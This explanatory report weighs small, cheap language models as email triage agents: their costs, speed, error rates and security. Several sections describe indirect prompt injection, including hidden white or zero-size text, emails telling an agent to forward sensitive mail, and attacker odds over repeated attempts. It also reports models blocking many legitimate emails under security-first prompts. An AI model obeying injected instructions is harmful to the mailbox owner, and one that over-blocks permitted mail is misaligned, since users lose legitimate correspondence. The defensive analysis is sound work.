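# Small, cheap language models as real-time triage agents: why they are chosen and what security risks follow

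## What a triage agent does and what it reads

A triage agent is a language model that reads each incoming item, such as an email, a support ticket or a security alert, and labels, ranks, routes, answers or acts on it. "Triage" comes from emergency medicine, where a nurse sorts patients by urgency before a doctor sees them. In an office the agent has to read everything that arrives and answer within seconds, so operators often use the smallest and cheapest models. Whether this is unsafe, as critics often object, depends a good deal on what happens to each message between arrival and archiving.

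### One email, step by step

Nylas, whose command-line tool connects programs to mailboxes, publishes a one-page recipe for a triage agent. The recipe is short enough that it is easy to follow what happens to a message, such as a customer's email telling a company that its payment page has stopped working.

A timer starts the script every fifteen minutes. The script fetches up to fifty unread messages from the mail server, with the sender, subject, body and a short preview of each. Many emails arrive as formatted pages, which a program has to convert to plain text before a language model can use them. That conversion can discard colour and font size, which human readers rely on without noticing. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* describes how this lets white text on a white background, or text at size zero, reach the model while remaining invisible to the person who opens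 the message.

Next the script assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives. In the recipe, the prompt describes four categories (urgent, action, for information, noise), then gives the sender, the subject and the first 200 characters of the preview, and ends with an instruction to return only the category name. The script treats any other answer as "for information", because models occasionally return a category that isn't on the list.

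The script then acts on the label. It archives noise and leaves "for information" messages alone. For the other two categories, it passes the full body to a second, larger model, which drafts a reply of at most three sentences. The message from the customer with the broken payment page should fall into one of these two categories, so that a draft is waiting for an employee to check and send. Nylas advises against sending replies automatically, reasoning that one wrong email is worse than one extra click.

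The last step is logging. The recipe appends the script's output to a file, but that output contains only what the mailbox commands report. It omits the text the model read and the label it returned, and an operator would need both to find out later why a complaint was archived. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses "harness" for the software that manages prompts, tools and the order of steps around a model. Every action passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep logs and enforce limits.

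### Labelling, helping on request, acting alone

Products that get the name "email agent" differ in who starts them and in what their output can set off.

The most limited design returns a label and stops. OpenAI sells this as the Decisions API, which *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes as a service for questions with bounded answers. The developer writes the question and the permitted answers, and the service returns a probability that some condition holds, a choice from the list, or a rating on an ordered scale. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API* gives the example of sorting support messages into billing, shipping and technical help, with an "other" option for everything else. A developer who wants the model to call an outside tool has to use a different interface. A company that runs such a classifier over all its mail has a triage agent, though it can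 do little by itself. Box, a document-storage company quoted in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), routes business documents this way and sends the low-confidence cases to human reviewers. Passing an item from the small model to a larger model or a person is called escalation.

An assistant acts only when someone asks it to do something, such as summarise a thread or answer a colleague, and that person usually looks at the result. Engadget gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which can send, forward, archive and trash messages in a Gmail account but cannot delete them permanently. It asks for approval before sending unless the user turns that off. Such an assistant reads a stranger's email only when the user asks for something that involves that email.

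An agent that acts unprompted has no such gate. A timer or the arrival of a message starts it, often with nobody watching, so anyone who knows the address can set it to work. The Nylas recipe describes an agent of this kind, but it limits the model to picking one of four words, and fixed code determines what each word does.

### Tool calls and permissions

Tool calls give many agents more freedom than that. A tool call is a structured request by the model that software carries out, such as archiving a message or sending a reply. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and fields to fill in. When the model's output names a tool and fills in its fields (for a reply, the recipient, subject and text), the software runs the request and returns the result to the model as text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, states that the developer's application executes the tool.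 Ordinary code can therefore always refuse a request before it runs.

An agent's permissions are the data it can read and the actions its software will carry out for it. They are part of the system around the model, so the operator can change them without changing the model. In the Nylas recipe, the small model sees three fields of each message, and its output can make the software create a draft, archive the message or do nothing. If the same model were connected to a tool for sending mail, it would also choose the recipient and the wording. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the potential damage from a failure scales with the trust and permissions the user has granted.

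### Tokens and tiers

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Developers charge by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input, and sell several models at different rates. A tier is a position in this range of models.

OpenAI offers its models in tiers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release in July, presents three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. According to Replicate's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the number indicates the generation and the name the tier, so that OpenAI can update each tier on its own schedule.

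The price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* now has a newer model under each of the July names. In September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra at the top of the range. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes that month's new Sol as mid-priced and the new Luna as the lower tier. GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

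| Name | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | did not exist | GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest work |
| Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship | GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work |
| Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra, lower cost | GPT-6.1 Terra, fast and efficient |
| Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna, fastest and cheapest | GPT-6 Luna, fastest and cheapest |

Sol has thus moved from the top of the range to the middle, while Luna has stayed at the bottom. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-5.6 Luna fairly compares the best model of July 2026 with the cheapest, but it does not directly measure the pair on sale in November. Other developers also sell cheap models. When Luna's price fell in July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

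"Small model" can also mean an open model, one whose files anyone may download, that is small enough to run on modest hardware. The Nylas recipe offers this as its privacy option, with Meta's Llama 3.1 running on the operator's own machine. A "large model" is one from a developer's most capable and most expensive generally available tier.

### A company with 50,000 emails a day

The running example is an invented company that receives 50,000 emails a day, or one every 1.7 seconds on average. Each email uses 1,500 input tokens, for the operator's instructions and the message, and 100 output tokens, for a label, a brief reason and perhaps a tool call. The daily total is 75 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. One email in a hundred is urgent, which makes 500 urgent messages a day among 49,500 others.

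The Nylas script as printed handles fifty messages every fifteen minutes, or 4,800 a day, which is less than a tenth of what the example company needs. It also processes far less text per email, about 150 tokens by Nylas's count, because its classifier sees only the start of each message. The example company lets its agent read whole messages, since a customer may well mention the broken payment page in the fourth paragraph. This increases the bill and lets strangers put more text in front of the agent.

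Most of what outsiders write is untrusted content, meaning text that the agent must read but whose author the operator does not control. Mail from colleagues can also contain it when someone forwards or quotes an outsider.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives one sequence of tokens and produces the tokens that come next. That sequence contains the operator's instructions, the email and the results of any earlier tool calls. For example, the template in the Nylas recipe pastes the sender, subject and preview into the middle of the instructions and sends the result as a single message.

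Database software solved a similar problem long ago by letting programs send commands and values separately, so that the database will not run a value as a command. A language model receives both instructions and data in a single sequence. Developers mark which parts of the sequence come from the operator, the user or a tool. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers have also set up an "instruction hierarchy" that defines how the model should behave when those sources conflict. But the markers are themselves part of the sequence, and the model has to learn to follow them. Learned behaviour tends to have exceptions.

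The Forum attributes prompt injection to systems that lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In direct prompt injection, a user types the malicious text into the system. Triage agents are mainly exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve the attacker. The Forum's example is an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. If the agent does what the attacker asked, the attack is called a hijack. OpenAI tests separately for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim.

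A triage agent has to take an email's contents seriously to do its job, so telling it to ignore them all is not a workable defense. A customer who writes that a matter cannot wait is giving evidence of urgency, but a salesman may write the same sentence to influence the label. The agent has to judge the claim by the sender and the rest of the message. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", told readers that nobody yet knows how to prevent it with complete reliability, and Engadget reports that experts disagree about whether anyone ever will. Large and small models both have this problem, though the attack's success rate may differ between them.

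### Why the number of attempts matters

The usual measure is the attack success rate: the share of attacks that succeed, always stated with the number of attempts allowed. Without that number the figure means little. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for ten emails and 63% for a hundred. A hundred emails is 0.2% of the example company's daily mail, which nobody would notice by volume alone.

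By the same formula, an attacker needs 69 emails for an even chance of success against a model that gives way once in a hundred attempts, and 693 against a more resistant model that gives way once in a thousand. The extra emails may be enough to trip a spam filter or exhaust someone's patience, but 693 emails are still under 1.5% of one day's mail.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The Nylas script sets the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its output, to zero. The same email will therefore get nearly the same answer every time, and an attacker gains little by resending it. Attackers do better if they vary the wording, and better still if they can see what worked. An agent that replies automatically gives outsiders that feedback, while one that only files mail gives them almost none.

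OpenAI's July card reports robustness to *known* prompt injection attacks, which probably overstates how well a model will resist new ones. Its jailbreak test is closer to facing a determined attacker, because its simulated attackers probe the model and adapt over a conversation. OpenAI describes this test as particularly hard at a high attacker budget, where the model has to withstand every scenario. The same reasoning applies to injection attacks on an inbox that accepts mail from anyone.

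### The argument against small models

The common case against using small models for this work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Small models make more mistakes than large ones.
2. Small models are easier to hijack.
3. Triage feeds them untrusted content.
4. Therefore small models should not do triage with permissions that matter.

Permissions matter here when using them mistakenly or maliciously would harm the company in a way it could not easily undo, such as by sending a confidential file to a stranger.

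OpenAI, which sells small models, provides some support for the first premise. It reports in the July card that its larger models tend to do better on factual accuracy and complex tasks, though neither of those is sorting mail. The second premise is a claim about measurements, and it could hold for one generation of models but not the next. The third is true of any model that does the job, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a large one, but it makes the second premise matter more.

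Even if all three are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow, because "more mistakes" and "easier to hijack" are comparisons and the conclusion is a prohibition. The prohibition is justified only if the difference between the tiers is big enough to matter at 50,000 emails a day, and if a large model is affordable and fast enough at that volume to be a real alternative. Since the conclusion covers only small models "with permissions that matter", the operator could also keep the small model and remove those permissions, an option that is easy to miss in the argument.

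## Why operators choose small models: cost, speed and data location

Price and speed mainly determine whether a large model is practical for triaging 50,000 emails a day. Operators also consider where the mail is processed and how well the model suits one narrow, repetitive task. Small models do well on most of these counts, although their actual price advantage is sometimes smaller than the difference in list prices.

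### The daily bill

The cost of running a triage agent on a hosted model follows from the token counts:

daily cost = emails × (input tokens per email × input price + output tokens per email × output price)

The example company uses 75 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens a day. If a large model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the company pays $300 for input and $100 for output, or $400 a day. At illustrative small-model prices of $0.20 and $1.00 per million, it pays $15 for input and $5 for output, or $20 a day. The difference is about $139,000 a year.

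Real small tiers cost about as much as the illustrative one. From 30 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) puts the reduction at roughly 80% and mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open models. The example company would have paid about $105 a day for Luna before the cut, so it would save more than $80 a day without changing its system.

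Anthropic's prices have fallen just as far. *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists Anthropic's small model at $1 for input and $5 for output. Willison noted that the input price was five times Luna's new one. *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the model's successor at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Daily bill for the example company |
|---|---|---|
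| Large model (illustrative) | $4.00 / $20.00 | $400 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's middle tier in July 2026 | $2.00 / $12.00 | $210 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $21 |
| Small model (illustrative) | $0.20 / $1.00 | $20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | $0.10 / $0.50 | $10 |

Haiku 4.5 costs ten times as much as Haiku 5.5, so prices vary widely even within the cheapest tier. An operator who chose a model a year ago may be paying far more than necessary.

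The formula assumes that every model writes 100 tokens per email. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually charge for it as output. If Luna wrote 900 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the company's daily bill would rise from $21 to $75. Outsiders also control the length of the input. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for inputs above 100,000 tokens, so an email that long would cost at least 250 times as much as an ordinary one. Operators can prevent this by capping message length.

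Discounts reduce the daily cost gap between the tiers. With prompt caching, a developer charges less for text the model has recently processed, such as the operator's instructions at the start of every prompt. Anthropic advertises savings of up to 90%. If 1,000 of the 1,500 input tokens are fixed instructions and both tiers offer the full discount on them, the large model costs $220 a day and the small one $11. The small model is still twenty times cheaper, but the daily saving falls from $380 to $209.

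Anthropic also offers Haiku 4.5 at half price for requests submitted in batches, which suits work that nobody is waiting for. Most of the company's mail isn't urgent, but the company can't batch it until something has separated it from the urgent mail.

### What an extra error costs

The bill doesn't include the cost of misjudging emails. If the small model's error rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the large model's, it makes 50 more errors a day. Those errors outweigh the $380 daily saving if they cost more than $7.60 each on average.

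The number of emails cancels out of this calculation. The small model saves $0.0076 per email, and dividing that by the difference in error rates gives the break-even cost at any volume:

break-even cost of an error = saving per email ÷ difference in error rates

| Extra errors by the small model | Extra errors per day | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 5 | $76 |
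| 0.1 percentage points | 50 | $7.60 |
| 1 percentage point | 500 | $0.76 |

Many errors cost little. If an employee who costs $30 an hour needs five minutes to find a misfiled message and pass it on, the error costs $2.50. At that price, the small model remains cheaper overall until it makes about 152 more errors a day than the large model, a difference in error rate of about 0.3 percentage points. But rare, expensive errors can sharply raise the average cost. If one of the 50 extra errors is archiving a report that the payment page is down, and the company loses $1,000 in sales before someone notices, that error alone costs more than twice the day's saving.

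The break-even figure also falls when models get cheaper. With the caching discount above, it drops from $7.60 to $4.18, because the small model saves the company less while its errors cost as much as before. An operator who chose a small model when large ones were expensive should therefore repeat the calculation from time to time.

### Speed and volume

Developers measure a model's speed by time to first token, which is the wait before the answer begins, and time to completion, which is the wait until it ends. Someone watching a reply appear on a screen notices the time to first token, but a triage agent depends on the time to completion because the harness can't archive or forward anything until it has the whole label or tool call.

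Once the model has read the prompt, the remaining wait is the number of output tokens multiplied by the time each one takes. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured the time per token on an NVIDIA B300, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Their test model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters, the learned numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. When serving one user, the GPU produced a token every 2.15 milliseconds, so a 100-token answer would take about a fifth of a second.

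A GPU can also batch requests, serving several users at once. With sixteen users, total output rose from 445 to 2,346 tokens a second, but each user waited about three times as long for each token. Manohararajah and Thangarasa are designing a rival chip and have an interest in making this trade-off look bad. It suits triage well, because the same 100-token answer would still take only about two-thirds of a second.

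The example company needs only 58 output tokens a second on average, about an eighth of what the GPU generated for a single user. Output speed would therefore not be a bottleneck for a model of this size. Input speed might be, because the agent processes fifteen input tokens for each output token, and the measurements cover only output.

A delay of a few seconds often makes no difference for an individual email. The Nylas script, for example, runs every fifteen minutes, so a message waits seven and a half minutes on average before a model processes it. Delay matters more where a filter withholds each message from the recipient until the model has responded.

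Processing time also affects the size of the queue. The average number of emails in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. With one email every 1.7 seconds, a model that takes 2 seconds per email has about one in progress, and a model that takes 25 seconds has fourteen or fifteen. A hosted service can process that many in parallel if the customer stays within its rate limit, which is the maximum number of requests or tokens the provider accepts from that customer in a given period, often a minute.

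The company averages 35 requests and about 56,000 tokens a minute. If a quarter of the day's mail arrives in one morning hour, the load rises to 208 requests and 333,000 tokens a minute. An operator should compare that peak with the provider's rate limit, because rejected requests delay urgent messages along with the rest.

### Where the mail is processed

A company's mail contains contracts, medical notes and passwords. Some operators can't send such text to an outside provider, and others prefer not to. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) note that many public bodies, research groups and engineering organisations need to keep data inside their own organisations. An operator who runs an open model locally also controls its version and settings, and so decides when the model changes.

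Small models help keep data in-house only when they are open models that fit on modest hardware. An email sent to a hosted model leaves the company whether the model is small, like Luna, or large, like Sol. If an operator needs a hosted model to run in a particular country, the choice may depend more on which models the provider offers there than on their tier. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card dated 31 August, marks some models as available only in certain regions.

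Local models have become good enough for some demanding work. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave them fifteen tasks with public transport and city data, such as cleaning timetables and writing reports, and automatically checked the files they produced. All the models ran on a single consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 6.5 gigabytes of memory and passed 80.0% of attempts, while the best local configuration passed 98.7%.

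These results came from agents that could run their code, check the output and fix mistakes. Among the Qwen models with more than 2 billion parameters, doing so raised pass rates by 24 to 65 percentage points over a single attempt without information about the input files. A triage agent rarely gets such feedback. If it wrongly archives a complaint, it sees no error message and has no sign of the mistake until the customer writes again.

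To keep the mail in-house, the company has to buy or rent hardware, keep it running and take over securing the model.

### The case for small models in agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for using small models in agents. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. They claim that such models are powerful enough for much of the work agents do, easier to adapt to it, and cheaper.

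Belcak and colleagues argue that an agent uses only a few of a general-purpose model's abilities. The model can write poetry and explain chemistry, but the software around it restricts it to a few kinds of request, each with a detailed prompt and a fixed output format. The operator still pays for the abilities the agent doesn't use. A small model, they argue, can learn the required format through fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task and takes a few hours on a GPU. The agent's own logs can supply the examples, and Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 of them as a rule of thumb. The example company handles that many emails in one or two days, though somebody would have to check the labels and remove personal data before training on them.

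They propose mixed systems for everything else, with small models as the default and large ones called in selectively.

On cost, they report that running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion, counted in delay, energy and computation. They take this range from earlier publications and did not measure it themselves. They also estimated how many of the large-model calls in three open-source agents a specialised small model could handle:

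- 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company
- 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows
- 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through their screens

Belcak and colleagues based these judgements on what each agent does, and did not test them by replacing the models and counting the failures. None of the three agents sorts mail.

One of several objections they answer is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can close the gap and that agents break complex problems into simple steps, for which broad understanding is of little use. This reply works less well for email triage, which is already a single step and is as complicated as the customer's message makes it. A model needs some general understanding of language to notice a sarcastic complaint in the fourth paragraph, however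 short the list of permitted labels.

Another objection is that large providers benefit from economies of scale. A provider serving thousands of customers can keep its hardware busy all day, while a company with its own specialised model pays for idle machines and the people who maintain them. Belcak and colleagues concede that "the jury is still out" on this.

There is some evidence that training a small model for one task can make it competitive with much larger models. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes models from the network company Cisco that are trained only to search a program's source code for files containing a given general category of software weakness. The models have 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the developers' own tests, the largest outperformed open models more than 200 times its size and came close to GPT-5.5. All 500 test tasks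 took about 15 minutes on one rented GPU and cost less than a dollar, compared with more than $100 for a comparable hosted model.

The developers report a speed of under two seconds per task, but that is the total time divided by 500, and a single task may take longer when many run at once. Accuracy was also low in absolute terms. The best Antares model scored 0.223 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of reported files that were right with the share of right files that were reported. A small model may therefore match a large one on a narrow task without either doing it well enough.

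OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, so operators who want to specialise a hosted model now have fewer options. This pushes them towards open models or writing better prompts.

### The cost of a task that succeeds

In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured part of what Belcak and colleagues had estimated. They wrote 30 tasks, ranging from following simple instructions to planning over many steps with a set of eight tools. They tested 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. A run passed only if the model reached the right answer, used the required tools and avoided forbidden behaviour, such as inventing a tool.

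To compare costs, the researchers divided the average cost of a run by the share of runs that passed. GPT-5 cost $0.020 per run and passed 59.9% of them, so each passed task cost $0.033. They calculated the open models' cost twice, once at $0.50 an hour for their own Mac and once at $0.50 to $2.50 an hour for a rented GPU, depending on the model's size.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per passed task, own Mac | Cost per passed task, rented GPU | Time per passed task |
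|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, 3 billion parameters | 40.0% | $0.00046 | $0.00046 | 3.3 s |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 55.2% | $0.00098 | $0.0030 | 7.1 s |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 59.9% | $0.0022 | $0.011 | 16 s |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 48.1% | $0.012 | $0.062 | 90 s |
| GPT-5 (hosted by OpenAI) | 59.9% | $0.033 | $0.033 | 41 s |

The comparison between Gemma 4 and GPT-5 is the most informative, because both passed about 60% of runs. Gemma was 15 times cheaper on the Mac, 3 times cheaper on a rented GPU and 2.5 times faster. Both did well on the easiest tasks and badly on the hardest, so the average is a poor guide to performance on any particular job.

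Granite was 71 times cheaper than GPT-5, but it passed only 40% of runs. An operator can benefit from that saving only if they can tell which runs passed. Qwen3, an open model, wrote long intermediate working and was slower and less successful than GPT-5. On a rented GPU, it also cost nearly twice as much per passed task.

The GPU prices are probably too high. They match the Mac's running time multiplied by the GPU's hourly rate, and a data-centre GPU would normally finish sooner. But both the Mac and GPU prices cover only the seconds the machine is working, and a company that runs a triage agent day and night also pays for idle time.

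The objection about economies of scale applies again to the example company. At the study's rates, a Mac costs $12 a day and a large rented GPU $60, excluding the staff to maintain them. In the price table, the hosted models Luna and Haiku 5.5 cost $21 and $10. At 50,000 emails a day, self-hosting may therefore save little or nothing compared with a hosted small model, and control over the data is the better reason for it. The 15-fold saving in *AgentFloor* is relative to GPT-5, the only large model it tested, at April 2026 prices.

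### When retries change the ranking

A model that costs less per run can cost more per passed task. In the *AgentFloor* data, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters cost $0.00037 per run on the Mac, and Ministral 3 with 8 billion cost $0.00054. But Qwen3 passed only 29% of runs, while Ministral 3 passed 55%, so each passed task cost $0.0013 with Qwen3 and $0.00098 with Ministral 3.

Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, worked out when such reversals happen. They assume that a task has *L* steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *ρ*, and that a single wrong step spoils the whole attempt. An attempt then succeeds with probability *ρ*^*L*. If each step costs *r*, the expected cost per successful task, including the failed attempts, is

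*r* × *L* ÷ *ρ*^*L*

In their example, one model gets 95% of steps right and another 99%. On a 20-step task, the weaker model succeeds 36% of the time and the stronger one 82%. The weaker model needs about 2.8 attempts per success, compared with 1.2 for the stronger. If it uses a tenth of the energy per step, its advantage shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold, and by 60 steps the stronger model uses less. The length at which two models change places is

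*L** = ln(*r*₂ ÷ *r*₁) ÷ ln(*ρ*₂ ÷ *ρ*₁)

where 1 is the cheaper, less reliable model and 2 the more expensive, more reliable one. With the twentyfold price difference in the running example and the same two reliabilities, the crossover comes at about 73 steps.

Siraj and Barbati tested the idea with 15 open models on two artificial tasks, keeping the running total of an order and updating a customer's account. They measured energy and time but not money. On 20-step order tasks, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, used about eleven times as much energy per success as a 3-billion-parameter model. But on 100-step order tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used 39 kilojoules per success, compared with 10.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model. In the harder account task, the 27-billion-parameter model became the most energy-efficient at about 50 to 60 steps. The formula's prediction fell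 within the margin of error for 72 of the 88 crossovers they observed, although they made and checked the predictions using the same runs.

Siraj and Barbati conclude that Belcak and colleagues are right about short tasks, but that their claim concerns the cost per call and can fail for the cost per finished task. Triage is about as short as a task can be. In Siraj and Barbati's three-step triage example, which uses invented figures, the smallest model uses about 90% less energy than the most reliable one. If the task is to assign a single label and the small model's price is a twentieth of the large one's, the small model stays cheaper per success unless its success rate is less than a twentieth of the large model's. Retries alone are therefore a poor reason to buy a large model for sorting mail, but they become a better one as an agent takes on more steps, such as looking up an order, checking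 the refund policy and writing to the customer.

This reasoning depends on someone noticing each failure. The Nylas script can detect when a model returns a category that isn't on the list, and could ask again for a fraction of a cent. But if the model labels a genuine complaint as noise, the script can't detect the error, so nobody retries that email and the company bears the full consequences.

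Siraj and Barbati use a separate rule for irreversible actions, which sets a minimum chance of success for a single attempt. If that minimum is 90%, a model that gets 95% of steps right qualifies only for tasks of up to two steps, and one that gets 99% right qualifies for tasks of up to ten. For longer tasks, they recommend changing the task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible step. For an agent that can send mail or issue refunds, adding that confirmation may help more than moving to the next model tier.

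## Mistakes a small model makes without any attacker

The argument against small models starts from the premise that they make more mistakes than large ones. Four kinds of mistake matter in triage: a wrong label on a single email, an answer that changes with the prompt or between runs, an instruction the model stops following during a long session, and a failure somewhere in a chain of steps. The evidence that larger models do better is much stronger for some of these than for others.

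### Wrong labels when urgent mail is rare

The example company receives 500 urgent emails and 49,500 non-urgent ones a day. Recall is the share of urgent emails that the agent labels urgent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-urgent emails that it labels urgent. The table compares two invented models whose rates look fairly close.

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 90% |
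| False alarm rate | 2% | 4% |
| Urgent emails found | 475 | 450 |
| Urgent emails missed | 25 | 50 |
| False alarms | 990 | 1,980 |
| Share of "urgent" labels that are right (precision) | 32% | 19% |
| Share of all labels that are right (accuracy) | 98.0% | 95.9% |

Even the better model is wrong about two of every three emails it marks urgent. There are 99 ordinary emails for each urgent one, so a small error rate on ordinary mail produces more alarms than the urgent mail does. If *b* is the share of mail that is urgent, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

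precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real at 95% recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because an agent that never labelled anything urgent would be right 99% of the time and beat both models, but it would miss every outage report.

The false alarms also take up people's time. If an employee spends a minute on each email marked urgent, the better model creates about 24 hours of work a day and the worse one about 40. Those extra 16 hours cost more than the company saves by using a small model. People who find that four alarms in five are false may start to skim the emails marked urgent. An operator can reduce false alarms by telling the agent to be stricter about what it marks urgent, but it will then miss more urgent mail.

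### How much the prompt matters

Researchers can measure labelling errors with phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to either proceed with the links in a message or block them. The phishing emails were written to fool human readers, not to hijack the agent.

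The test set had 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the text, and the phishing emails contained real malicious links from public lists. Each model judged every email under ten system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions about the agent's role and priorities. The models made 220,000 judgements in total.

GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its prompt put security first, but 97% when the prompt described an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, which OpenAI released in 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how Luna would behave. But an operator who wants a tidy inbox could easily write something like the second prompt.

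With the security prompt, the 11 models on average let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones. With the efficiency prompt, they let through 55% of phishing emails and blocked 26% of legitimate ones.

Not every cheap model has swings as large as GPT-4o-mini's. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 caught an average of 94.6% of phishing emails over six general prompts, almost as many as OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.2, which caught 94.7%. Averages that high mean that neither model missed more than about a third of the phishing emails under any one prompt. But Haiku also blocked 81% of legitimate mail, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2.

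Litvak then wrote more specific prompts. The most useful instruction was to check whether the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) matched the domain of the links. The table shows each model's results with the general prompts and with the specific prompt that worked best for it.

| Model | Phishing caught / legitimate mail blocked, general prompts | Same, best specific prompt |
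|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% / 15.1% | 93.7% / 3.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% / 51.7% | 93.4% / 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6% / 81.2% | 90.9% / 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's middle tier | 96.9% / 70.2% | 90.2% / 4.6% |

With a good prompt, the cheaper model of each pair caught as much phishing as the more expensive one but blocked more legitimate mail. This difference would matter more in an inbox than in the test set, which was half phishing, because an inbox has a larger share of legitimate mail. If 1% of the example company's mail were phishing, GPT-4o-mini would block 1,881 legitimate emails a day and GPT-5.2 would block 990.

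The figures for the specific prompts are probably too good. Litvak chose each model's best prompt using the same emails that produced its score. The sender and link domains also matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, so the rule worked far better than it would in an office where people share documents and meeting links from outside services. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them and Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheap model from xAI, blocked 89. A phisher can also defeat the rule by registering a matching domain.

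A prompt that helps one model can have no effect on another or make it worse. In their 30-task test of tool use, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly solved one planning task but wrote the answer as text instead of submitting it through the required tool. Adding one sentence that told it to submit raised its score on that task from zero out of five to five out of five. The same sentence made no difference to four other models, including GPT-5, which had failed earlier in the task. Another prompt, which told models to plan first, then act, then submit, lowered the scores of all four models tested. Ministral, which often wrote a careful plan and then stopped, lost 33 percentage points.

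An operator therefore has to test the prompt again when switching from a large model to a small one, or from one small model to another.

### Answers that change from run to run

Even with a fixed prompt, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o, a large model at the time, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but had only a 25% chance of completing a task on all of eight attempts.

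If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only 2% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably and rarely succeeded at others. An operator who tries each sample email only once can't tell which ones the model handles reliably, whatever the model's size.

Setting the temperature to zero, as the Nylas script does, removes most of this variation but doesn't make the answers more accurate. A model that misreads a certain kind of complaint will then do so consistently.

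The harness can catch any answer that isn't the required one-digit verdict and ask again. Litvak counted how often models gave such answers. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, did so in 20% of cases. GPT-4o-mini failed in 24 of 18,000 cases and Haiku 4.5 in 7, while the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 failed in 502. At the example company's volume, Sonnet's rate would mean about 1,400 unusable answers a day and GPT-4o-mini's would mean 67.

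### The deletion of Summer Yue's emails

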